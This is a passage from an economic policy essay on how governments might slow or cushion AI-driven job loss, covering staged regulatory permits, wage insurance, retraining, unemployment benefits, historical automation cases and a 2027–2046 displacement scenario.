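Few office workers have that kind of power, because few of those exposed to AI belong to a union. Brookings calls this "the great mismatch". A strike by an insurer's claims handlers would also put less pressure on the insurer if AI could process most of the claims. In France and some other European countries, governments can extend a union contract to every firm in an industry, which protects workers without a union and stops rivals from undercutting the firms that signed. American law has no general equivalent.

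### Permission in stages

A government can also let AI take over a kind of work gradually. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

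Doctors' workload falls sharply at the end of these stages. At first the AI saves them little time, because a doctor still has to look at every case. After 500 patients, one doctor could oversee the system by checking 20 cases a week, whether it treats 100 people a week or 10,000.

The stages depend on the number of patients, so the AI moves through them faster if more people use it. If Utah adds no other conditions, the timing would be as follows.

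| New patients per day | Doctor approves each prescription for | Weekly sampling starts after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 50 days |
| 50 | 2 days | 10 days |
| 250 | Less than a day | 2 days |

A state that wanted to give doctors time to adjust could set a minimum length for each stage, such as a year. It could also demand more evidence. A common statistical rule is that when a test finds no serious errors, the true error rate is probably below three divided by the number of cases.

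| Patients treated without a serious error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors | Time needed at 50 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 2 days |
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 months |

Five hundred patients may be enough for acne cream, where a mistake usually means a rash, but for heart drugs a regulator should want something closer to the last row. A safety rule would then slow job loss most in the work where mistakes do the most harm, which seems better than slowing everything equally. Some patients would wait longer for a cheap prescription, which is a bigger drawback if the AI turns out to be as good as a doctor.

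Utah's pilot is only two months old, and no results are available. It covers such a small part of medicine that it probably threatens few jobs so far. A company that dislikes one state's stages can start in another.

California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from a second agency. Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, got its first California testing permit in 2014. In August 2023 the state let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

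The permits didn't cause all nine years of delay, because for most of that time the cars weren't ready. But they let the state return to an earlier stage when something went wrong. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis about a year later. An employer can't go back as easily after it has dismissed its drivers, which is a good reason to complete the stages before any layoffs.

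Trucks have faced stricter limits. For years California kept driverless trucks of more than about five tons off its roads. In 2025 its motor vehicle department proposed to allow them under the same three kinds of permit, and to require 500,000 miles of testing before a company could move from one permit to the next. A fleet of 50 trucks, each driving 2,000 miles a week, would cover that distance in only five weeks.

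California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 and another in 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a rule would leave haulage companies with little reason to buy driverless trucks, as would a strict limit on layoffs.

When the company Aurora began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, Texas did not require a state permit. Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, not because state rules required it. Texas has since passed a law requiring a permit.

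None of these permits limits how many driverless vehicles a company may run once it reaches the last stage. To phase in driverless trucks over many years, as Dimon suggested, a state would have to cap their number and raise the cap a little each year. New York City has capped its yellow taxis since 1937 by requiring each one to have a permit called a medallion. By 2014 a medallion sold for more than $1 million, so much of the cap's benefit went to existing owners. A state could avoid that by auctioning one-year truck permits and using the money to help drivers. The cap would then work much like a tax on each driver a company replaces, except that the state would choose the number of trucks and the auction would set the price.

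## Insurance and retraining for workers who lose their jobs

Even a policy that succeeds in slowing job loss leaves some people out of work, because it only spreads the losses over more years. A government can instead let employers replace workers at their own pace and help those workers afterwards. The United States has tried this for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, by topping up their pay if they took a lower-paid job or by training them for a new one.

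### How wage insurance worked

Trade Adjustment Assistance mostly paid for retraining and gave trainees longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead. *Income for Older Workers*, a guide from Wisconsin's Department of Workforce Development, gives the example of someone who moves from a $40,000 job to a $30,000 one. The programme paid half of the gap, $5,000 a year, for two years, so the worker had $35,000 a year during that time and $30,000 afterwards.

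The Department of Labor's rules stopped the payments after 104 weeks or $10,000, whichever came first. Anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year did not qualify for them.

| Old pay | New pay | Payment per year | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | Two years |
| $70,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | Eight months, until it reached $10,000 |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | None | – |

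These limits suited factory workers better than office workers. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, 75% of participants in the trade programme in one year came from manufacturing and two-thirds were men, whereas the clerical workers whom Manning and colleagues consider most vulnerable to AI are mostly women. The programme also covered only people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition, so an insurance claims handler replaced by AI would not have qualified.

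Congress let the programme lapse, and it stopped taking new cases on 1 July 2022 (Department of Labor, 2022). According to Wisconsin's guide, wage insurance is not currently available even to workers in older cases. A bill to renew the programme, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), went to a House committee in March.

### What wage insurance achieved

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure the programme's effect. The study followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those just under. The two groups should have had nearly the same prospects apart from wage insurance.

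Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. The economists therefore looked for the same jump at 50 among workers whose firms had applied to the trade programme and been turned down. Those workers faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance.

| Two years after the job loss | Jump at age 50 in the share employed | Jump at age 50 in earnings, as a share of old pay |
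|---|---|---|
| Firms the programme accepted | +8.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Firms it turned down | −7.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Estimated effect of wage insurance | +16.5 points | +14.1 points |

About half of the estimated effect comes from the firms that the programme turned down, so the estimate depends on whether their workers are a fair comparison. A check at age 55, when disability rules ease again but wage insurance doesn't change, supports the method. Employment among workers from the accepted firms fell at 55 by about as much as it had at 50 among workers from the rejected firms.

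Being eligible for wage insurance raised workers' earnings by about $18,300, or 27%, over four years, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. By the end of the four years, eligible workers were no more likely to have a job than they would have been without the insurance.

They were also no more likely to change industry. Supporters had hoped wage insurance would help people move into growing lines of work and learn on the job. Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016) calls learning on the job the best way to retrain. Wage insurance's failure to increase moves between industries is a serious limitation if AI keeps spreading, because a 52-year-old clerk who quickly finds another clerical job may lose that one too.

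The programme cost roughly $3,100 per eligible worker, and the government got back about $10,800 through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

A national scheme might not do as well. Fewer than 0.3% of people claiming unemployment benefits were eligible for the trade programme's wage insurance. Some of them may have taken jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got, in which case the country gained less than the participants did. Employers also didn't know who was eligible, but if every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers could offer lower pay and let the government make up half of the difference.

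The rules also affect how many people use wage insurance. A Canadian experiment paid 75% of the gap between old and new wages but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few managed to use it. A German scheme made people apply before they started the new job, and few took part. Tawil recommends designing and piloting wage insurance now. A pilot that covered everyone in one state would show whether employers cut wages in response. The trade programme was too small to show this.

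### Covering everyone who loses a job

The economist Robert Litan has proposed broader wage insurance since the 1980s. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, a 2005 Brookings paper he wrote with two co-authors, proposed covering all full-time workers who permanently lost their jobs, whatever the cause. The insurance would have paid half of their lost earnings for two years, up to $10,000 a year. Because it would cover any cause, no one would have to prove that AI led to a layoff, the problem that makes an automation tax so hard to administer.

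The 2005 plan would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $25 per American worker at the time. The 2016 proposal put the net cost at several billion dollars in a normal year and several times that in a severe recession. In autumn 2026, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* returned to the idea of insuring workers, this time against disruption from AI.

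Whether such insurance stays affordable depends mainly on how many people claim at once. If everyone displaced at the peak of Levy Yeyati's slow transition claimed $5,600, the average payment in the trade programme, wage insurance would cost about $25 billion a year. At the peak of the fast transition, it would cost $84 billion a year, or about 0.3% of American output. The country could afford that, but the payments go only to people who have found another job.

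### Retraining

Phil Gramm, a former US senator, and Michael Solon are sceptical that the government can do much to help people into new work. They argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier programmes did little for workers and raised costs for society. Some of the evidence supports them. According to *Adjusting to Automation*, only 37% of people who trained through the trade programme found work in the occupation they had trained for. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs.

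That evaluation had to match workers by their characteristics, which is difficult when people in worse trouble are more likely to ask for help. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, had a better method. Some government investigators approved more applications to the trade programme than others did, so whether a group of workers got help was partly luck. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. The renewal bill's sponsor also uses the $50,000 figure. Hyman and his co-authors on the wage insurance study put the programme's benefit at $2.70 for each dollar of net public cost.

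*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a 2025 study by Hyman and three other economists, covers 1.6 million periods of participation in federal job training programmes between 2012 and 2023. It compares people who trained with similar people who received only help with their job search. Training raised the earnings of people from AI-exposed occupations, though by about 25% less than it did for others. Within the exposed group, people who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Sending every displaced clerk on an AI course may therefore be a mistake.

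The gains came mostly from recent years, when employers were short of staff. Training may help much less if AI displaces many people at once and employers can choose among them. People who signed up for training may also have been more determined than those who didn't, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

**Training for known vacancies.** Some programmes ask local employers which jobs they can't fill, then train people for those jobs. In randomised trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed in 2022, such programmes raised earnings by between just over 10% and nearly 40%, mainly by getting people into better-paid occupations.

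One of these programmes, Year Up, takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished school but don't have a degree. They train for about six months and then spend six months as interns. Year Up raised their earnings by more than $7,000 a year for several years. It cost about $28,000 per person, and the employers who took the interns paid more than half of that.

Programmes like Year Up are hard to expand quickly. They select applicants carefully and turn many away, so the results might be worse for a typical displaced worker. Employers also have a limited number of vacancies for trainees to fill. Several of the most successful programmes prepare people for technical support and office jobs, which AI may soon do.

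### Unemployment insurance

Most Americans who lose a job to AI can't get wage insurance or a place on a good training course, so they rely on unemployment insurance. It usually replaces about half of a worker's former pay for up to 26 weeks, with a weekly cap that varies widely by state. In 2025 the cap was $275 in Florida, about a quarter of the maximum in Massachusetts. Only about three in ten unemployed Americans receive benefits at any one time, because many don't qualify, don't apply or have used them up.

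Twenty-six weeks of unemployment benefits is enough for someone waiting for a similar job to appear, but not for someone who has to change occupation. In Levy Yeyati's model, retraining and finding a job takes about nine and a half months even without a queue, so the benefits would run out more than three months too early.

The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) thinks health insurance is an even bigger obstacle. After a layoff, Americans insured through their employer must either pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own or buy a private plan. That makes long retraining unaffordable for many families, even if the course is free.

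The think tank Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would set a national minimum benefit, let more people qualify and automatically extend benefits when layoffs surge. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, another think tank, also wants Congress to act before the scale of job loss is clear. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. The centre doesn't expect benefits alone to be enough, and Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies too.

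Better unemployment insurance would help in an ordinary recession even if AI displaced hardly anyone. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who studied how AI might affect the federal budget, think policies that work in many different scenarios are especially valuable.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that displacement would also leave fewer people paying into social insurance. American employers pay the federal unemployment tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, a limit unchanged since 1983.

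### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark helps displaced workers on a much larger scale. Its system, known as flexicurity, makes it fairly easy for employers to dismiss workers, but gives those workers generous benefits and a lot of help finding new work. Members of an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90% of their former pay for two years, though benefits are capped at roughly $3,000 a month, so most full-time workers get a smaller share. In return, they have to look for work and take part in training or other programmes.

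The Danish government spends close to 2% of national output on training, job-search help and subsidised jobs, compared with about 0.1% in the United States. A Danish firm can therefore adopt AI and dismiss staff more easily than firms in many other European countries, and the public bears more of the cost. This approach is more likely to speed up AI adoption than to slow it. It also avoids John Cochrane's objection that firms hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss.

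Sweden relies more on employers and unions. Under collective agreements, employers pay a small percentage of their wage bill to job security councils, traditionally about 0.3%, or $150 a year on a $50,000 salary. When a firm announces layoffs, a council's advisers start working with the affected staff during their notice period. According to the OECD, about 85% of displaced Swedish workers find a new job within a year, one of the highest rates among its members. Nobody knows how much of that is due to the councils, because they help people who often have good prospects anyway.

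Since 2022 Sweden has also paid people to retrain while they still have a job. Someone in mid-career who has worked for at least eight of the past 14 years can study full-time for up to 44 weeks on as much as 80% of their pay, subject to a ceiling. This lets a claims handler, for example, leave a shrinking occupation before layoffs start.

American unions have far fewer members than Nordic ones, so the United States couldn't simply copy these systems. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also bring workers into contact with unions. There is a precedent in Denmark, where most unemployment funds have links to unions. But the proposal would be difficult to pass in Congress, and American unions would have to build an organisation that Danish ones have had for more than a century.

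### If job loss came five times faster

If AI displaces 100,000 people in a state over 20 years, 5,000 lose their jobs each year. If training centres and employers can move 5,000 people a year into new work, nobody has to wait. But if the same 100,000 people lose their jobs over four years, 25,000 join the queue each year and only 5,000 leave it. The last person to lose a job then waits 16 years, and the average wait is eight years.

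The state could slow the job losses, expand its capacity, or both. This table is based on the assumption that job losses are spread evenly over the period and that nobody gives up.

| Job losses spread over | People helped into work each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5,000 | None |
| 4 years | 5,000 | 8 years |
| 8 years | 5,000 | 6 years |
| 4 years | 10,000 | 3 years |
| 8 years | 10,000 | 1 year |
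| 4 years | 25,000 | None |

In theory, extra training capacity can therefore replace delay completely. Doubling capacity also shortens the wait more than doubling the length of the transition does, because slowing job losses only reduces the number of people who join the queue each year, while extra capacity also helps those already waiting. A state that moderately expands training and moderately slows job losses gets most of the benefit without a long delay or a huge training system.

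Training capacity is hard to build in time. A state can rent classrooms within weeks, but training nursing instructors takes years, and many of the extra places would stand empty after the surge in demand. When Sweden introduced its study grants, so many people applied that some waited months for a decision, even though the country was not going through mass displacement.

Job losses may also come in bursts, even if AI spreads gradually. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Danish unemployment roughly doubled in the two years after the 2008 financial crisis, from under 4% to more than 7%, despite Denmark's spending on job-search help. If a country waits for a burst of job losses before hiring instructors, they probably won't be ready until the worst is over.

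Cash benefits are much easier to expand than training. Unemployment insurance can keep paying people in a fast transition if the government is willing to borrow and the benefits last long enough, but it doesn't shorten the queue for training. Wage insurance shortens it a little, because some people accept a lower-paid job instead of waiting, but only while employers have vacancies. If 15 million people are looking for work, helping each of them search harder mostly changes which of them get hired.

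When there are no vacancies to train people for, a government can create jobs. Edwards suggests letting people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits, starting with an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service programme. In the example, 5,000 public jobs a year in work the state needs would add as much capacity as doubling the number of training places. Unlike a course, a job also produces something and pays a wage from the first day.

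### People who were never hired

Most of these measures are designed for people who have lost a job. Wage insurance compensates for a drop in salary, so it cannot help a 22-year-old who never got a first job. American unemployment insurance requires a record of recent work. Sweden's job security councils help people who had an employer, and its study grants require eight years of work. Most of the displacement so far has come from reduced hiring, so these schemes would miss it.

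Denmark is an exception because graduates who join an unemployment fund soon after finishing their studies can claim a reduced benefit for up to a year, even if they have never had a job. The benefit gives them time to look for suitable work, but it doesn't replace the experience of a first job.

Year Up does more to solve that problem because it includes six months in a workplace. Its cost of $28,000 per person looks worthwhile if earnings stay $7,000 a year higher for at least four years. Extending it to a million young people a year would cost $28 billion a year, but employers would be unlikely to offer that many internships if AI had taken over interns' work.

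Wage insurance could also be adapted for people starting out. A Canadian programme for single parents on welfare paid half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark rather than their previous pay. It raised employment and paid for itself, according to research that Hyman and colleagues cite. With a benchmark of $45,000, a graduate who took a $35,000 job at a small firm would receive an extra $5,000 a year. But many young people would have taken such jobs anyway, so a scheme for all of them would cost far more per extra job than one for displaced workers. Limiting it to jobs that provide real training would reduce the cost and give graduates some of the experience that entry-level office work used to offer.

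## What a 20-year transition might look like

Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually do 35% of all work and has already taken over a tenth of that. His formula for the yearly peak in job loss works for any speed:

```
speed              =  4.39 / years from 10% to 90% of adoption
peak displacement  =  35% × speed / 4
```

The people in this table come from an American labour force of about 170 million.

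| | 20-year transition | Five-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Peak displacement per year, share of the workforce | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Peak displacement per year, people | 3.3 million | 13.1 million |
| Compared with all layoffs in 2025 | 15% | 62% |
| Compared with all hires in 2025 | 5% | 21% |
| Displaced over the whole period | 48 million | 48 million |

The comparisons use figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). In 2025 American employers made 21.2 million layoffs and discharges and 63 million hires, and workers quit 38 million times. The pace of layoffs was similar in July 2026, at 1.7 million for the month, according to the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

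Layoffs rose by 1.2 million between 2024 and 2025 without a recession. A rise of 3.3 million would hurt, but the labour market absorbs changes of roughly that size. The only recent precedent for 13 million extra job losses a year is the brief shutdown of 2020, when most people who lost their jobs expected to return to the same employer.

The comparison with layoffs makes both transitions look easier than they would be. A builder laid off when a project ends can look for work on another site, and some people appear in the layoff figures twice in one year. Finding work is harder for someone whose occupation is shrinking everywhere.

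Retirement is a better comparison. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are spread evenly, 2.5% of the workforce, or about 4.3 million people, retires each year. That is more than the number displaced at the peak of the 20-year transition, but only a third of the number at the peak of the five-year one. In principle, the slower transition could happen without forcing anyone out of work if every job that disappeared were one a retiring worker had just left, but the two won't always match because AI will take over much more of some occupations than of others.

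Twenty years would still be quick for a technology this important. The economist Michael Webb told 80,000 Hours that electricity and computers each took about 30 years to reach half of their eventual adoption. In a 20-year transition that began in 2027, AI would reach the halfway point at the end of 2036, 14 years after ChatGPT appeared.

### Shrinking without layoffs

If every employer in an occupation with 100,000 workers stopped hiring, and 2.5% of the remaining workers left each year, 97,500 would be left after one year, about 88,000 after five and about 60,000 after 20. The table shows how far the occupation would shrink if workers left at other rates.

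| | Leave each year | Smaller after five years | Smaller after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, at the 2014 rate | 1.1% | 5% | 20% |
| Radiologists, at the 2022 rate | 2.5% | 12% | 40% |
| An invented occupation | 7.5% | 32% | 79% |
| Customer service representatives | About 12.5% | 49% | 93% |

The customer service figure is an estimate from the government's 2024 employment projections. They show roughly 365,000 openings a year in an occupation of nearly three million people, almost all to replace workers who leave it. The 60% turnover at call centres would overstate how many people leave the occupation, because many of those agents move to another call centre.

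Customer service employment could therefore halve in five years with hardly any layoffs, while radiology employment would take most of 30 years to halve the same way. A limit on layoffs would slow job loss a great deal in radiology but only a little in customer service.

These rates would not stay constant for two decades. Fewer people quit when there are few other jobs to move to, but a workforce with no new hires gets older, so a larger share of it retires each year. After 20 years without recruits, the youngest workers would be in their forties. If AI then turned out to be worse at the job than employers had hoped, few people would be left to teach beginners.

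Attrition protects current workers but leaves fewer openings for new ones. At a departure rate of 7.5%, employers in the invented occupation would normally hire 7,500 replacements a year, or 150,000 over 20 years. If they hire nobody, the occupation loses 79,000 jobs without layoffs, but 150,000 people, most of them young, miss out on a job in it. The fall in hiring of workers in their early twenties in AI-exposed jobs may be an early example.

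Webb thinks this is roughly how a sensible planner would arrange things. People who have spent decades learning an occupation keep their jobs, and young people avoid a career with no future. He says automation most hurts older workers in towns with one large employer. This is a good argument as long as other occupations are hiring, but if employers in most office occupations stop hiring in the same few years, a 22-year-old will have few office jobs to switch to.

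Employers could share the burden more evenly by replacing half the people who leave. The invented occupation would then shrink by 53% in 20 years instead of 79%, and about 53,000 new people would join it. If AI could do the work sooner, employers would have to pay more staff than they needed.

### Telephone operators

The United States has already automated one large entry-level occupation, telephone operator, over several decades. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

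Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why this took so long. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers who were stuck. AT&T had to change its telephones, directories and accounts, and teach the public to dial. Callers used to ask for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let them dial the first letters of the name.

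The machines also saved much more in cities than in small towns. A network of 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections, which made manual switching slow and expensive. A village exchange might need only one operator, and replacing her saved very little.

The number of telephone operators kept rising after 1920, according to the later census figures in Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators* (2020), although people often say it peaked that year, as Webb does.

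| Year | Bell telephones with dial service | Operators in the telephone industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Very few | About 140,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | Nearly 190,000 |
| 1950 | More than 60% | 342,000 |
| 1984 | All | 40,000 |

The number of telephone operators clearly grew for at least 30 years after AT&T began to replace them with machines, because Americans made so many more calls. The exact changes are uncertain because the counts come from different sources. Someone who looked at national operator employment in 1950 could have concluded that the machines were harmless.

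Within any one city, the change was abrupt. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the switch to dial took a few minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that switched before 1940 with cities that had not yet done so. It found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a city switched. To follow women whose surnames changed when they married, the study used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online.

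The earlier working paper, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), gives detailed results for women who were already operators. Ten years later, those whose city had switched were 8 percentage points (about a third) less likely to be operators than those whose city had not. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Among those still working, the typical pay of their occupation had fallen by 5%, while it had risen by 8% for operators in other cities.

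Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have a job as those who entered before it. The share of young working women employed as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5, which made up for most of the loss. Many of the new secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so businesses had probably found new uses for people who would once have become operators.

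That is the most encouraging evidence in this section, but it has limits. More of the replacement jobs were in restaurants than in offices, and restaurants paid less. Employment of young women did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Telephone operators also made up only about 2% of working women, and the machine that replaced them took over only one task. Offices everywhere wanted more typists at the time, but AI can do part of a typist's work too.

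The operators' history also shows that a job with high turnover can matter to far more people than it employs at any one time. Turnover was up to 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that, as a result, up to 15% of women born around 1900 may have been operators at some point.

### Coal in Germany and Britain

Germany closed its hard coal mines slowly and on purpose. The industry employed about 600,000 people in the late 1950s and a little over 30,000 in 2007, when the government, the mining company and the union agreed to end subsidies by 2018. The last mine closed in December 2018. The company avoided compulsory layoffs by moving younger miners to other pits or retraining them, and underground workers could leave from about age 50 with payments until their pension began.

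Britain's coal industry also shrank gradually for decades, but most of what remained closed quickly. Britain had about 170 pits when miners went on strike in 1984 over planned closures. Ten years later fewer than 20 were left, and well over 100,000 jobs had been lost. Unemployment in the coalfields rose much less than these losses would suggest, because many former miners stopped looking for work and moved on to sickness benefits. Levy Yeyati's model predicts this kind of exit from the labour force when too many people lose their jobs at once.

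The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because British miners lost their jobs when national unemployment was high and after a bitter political fight, and many took large redundancy payments. But Britain's own slower closures in the 1960s, when other industries were hiring, caused much less lasting unemployment, which suggests that timing matters as well as speed.

Over the decades, German taxpayers spent well over €100 billion to keep open mines that couldn't compete with imported coal. This protected the miners better than their towns. The miners reached their pensions, but nobody replaced the jobs their children might have had. Gelsenkirchen, once one of Europe's main coal cities, still has one of the highest unemployment rates in Germany.

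If the US government paid insurers to keep surplus claims handlers until they retired, it would probably get a similar result. The cost would be easier to justify for a few hundred thousand people close to retirement than for 48 million people of all ages.

### A scenario for 2027 to 2046

This section describes a scenario, not a forecast. It assumes that AI keeps improving but never does more than 35% of today's work, that a 20-year transition begins in January 2027, and that displacement follows the smooth curve.

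| Years | Adoption complete at the end | People displaced | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 25% | 8.9 million | 1.8 million |
| 2032–2036 | 50% | 14.9 million | 3.0 million |
| 2037–2041 | 75% | 14.9 million | 3.0 million |
| 2042–2046 | 90% | 8.9 million | 1.8 million |

Until 2031, most of the lost jobs are in work that employers can hand to AI without anyone's permission and where mistakes cost little to fix, such as answering routine enquiries, processing forms and writing simple code. Most of the losses are vacancies that employers never open. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

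These first years are the time to prepare, because job loss is still manageable and several useful measures are slow to take effect. A government could pay employers to offer apprenticeships in place of the entry-level jobs that are disappearing. It could also train the people who will later teach others. In one version of his model, Levy Yeyati lets retraining capacity grow by 5% a year. At that rate, it would be 63% larger when job loss peaks at the end of 2036. In a five-year transition, job loss would peak in the middle of 2029, when capacity would be only 13% larger.

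Between 2032 and 2036, AI takes over more of the work in occupations where people stay longer, such as claims handling, bookkeeping and office administration. In some of them, attrition no longer covers the fall in jobs, and people in their forties and fifties start to lose theirs. Wage insurance and long retraining courses would matter most in these years, so a government would need to have tested them already.

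The United States has had a recession every seven or eight years on average since 1980, so a 20-year transition would probably include two or three. Employers tend to automate during recessions. If half of the job losses for 2032 to 2036 came in one recession year, about 7.4 million people would lose their jobs to AI that year. That is more than twice the peak of the smooth curve and over half the peak of the five-year transition, so a 20-year transition could still include a year that felt like the five-year one.

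One way to limit this is short-time work, in which a firm cuts everyone's hours and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, helped the country avoid a rise in unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis, according to AI Frontiers. Such schemes work best when the jobs will come back. In an AI recession some would not, so the support should probably end after a year or so and include training.

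About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if total pay fell by a tenth, the government would lose about 7.5% of its revenue, or roughly $400 billion a year. Total pay may not fall at all if displaced workers find other jobs, so Congress could pass a law before 2032 that automatically raises taxes on consumption, capital or AI, but only if labour's share of national income falls. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, which grew out of a December 2025 workshop, argues for treating AI as a "macro-critical transition" rather than an ordinary technology shock.

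From 2037 to 2041, AI spreads further into work where mistakes can injure people and regulators have required staged trials, such as driving lorries, prescribing common drugs and reading low-risk scans. Many people who do this work are well paid and trained for years. Older workers may need another job more than retraining. South Korea's public programme for people over 60 provided work for about 840,000 of them in 2021.

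By the last five years, the employers still to adopt AI are mostly small ones and public bodies with old systems, much like the village telephone exchanges that automated late. The government can begin to lift the policies that slow job loss, since fewer people lose their jobs each year and most of those who were in mid-career in 2027 have retired or are close to it.

In the five-year transition, all of this happens by the end of 2031. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 chooses a subject when AI has taken over less than a quarter of the work it will eventually do, and graduates when it has taken over more than four-fifths. A law passed in 2028 would probably take effect after the peak. Governments would have to rely mainly on cash payments.

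### Income that doesn't depend on a job

A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of national output and more than half of current federal revenue. That is hard to justify while most adults have jobs. The government could start the payments fairly quickly, since it sent payments to most Americans within weeks in the spring of 2020.

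Autor and Thompson prefer universal basic capital, in which everyone owns a share of the country's productive assets from birth. They worry that voters and politicians look down on people who depend on payments, and that a basic income would need political support every year. Owners, by contrast, would have a right to their dividends. To give people real influence, the stakes would have to be large, come with votes and be hard to sell quickly to the rich.

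Autor and Thompson accept that spreading ownership widely would take decades, even if the government started now. If the government put $10,000 into shares for every child born in 2027, and the shares grew by 5% a year after inflation, each child would have about $24,000 in today's money at 18. Taking out 4% each year would provide $960, much less than a basic income of $12,000. A fund that could pay every adult $12,000 a year would need about $81 trillion, or roughly two and a half years of American output.

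A public wealth fund could help adults sooner by owning shares on everyone's behalf and paying an equal dividend. AI Frontiers mentions Norway and Alaska as models. Both built their funds with oil money, and Alaska's has usually paid residents between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. AI companies might transfer some of their shares to the fund, or the government could buy shares for it. The fund would grow most if AI made these companies extremely valuable, which is also when people would most need the money. Otherwise, people would probably still have their wages.

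In the 20-year scenario, a government would therefore set up the fund in the first few years, when the dividends are too small to matter. It would introduce a basic income only if wages or employment fell and stayed low. AI Frontiers also suggests providing health care, childcare and education separately from employment. In the United States, health care should come well before the other two, because losing a job often means losing insurance.

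### If AI takes the new jobs too

The scenario depends on AI stopping at 35% of today's work and on displaced people finding something else to do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what could happen to wages if AI goes further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks on the list. They eventually do all of them if the list has an end, but people keep some work if some tasks are always out of reach. The paper's dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that it was 5 to 20 years away.

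| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

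Wages can collapse before machines can do everything, because automation is in a race with investment. When machines take over a task, the people who did it crowd into the tasks that are left, which lowers their pay. When firms build more machines, they produce more of everything that machines can do, and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. With the numbers that Korinek and Suh chose, output is:

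```
output = 0.5 / (m² / capital  +  (1 - m)² / workers)
```

In this formula, m is the share of tasks that machines can do, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. Capital starts at 4.6 per worker. The starting value of m is 61% because it includes everything that existing machines do. The formula holds until machines can do so many tasks that some people have to work on ones a machine could do just as well. After that, one more worker adds no more output than one more machine.

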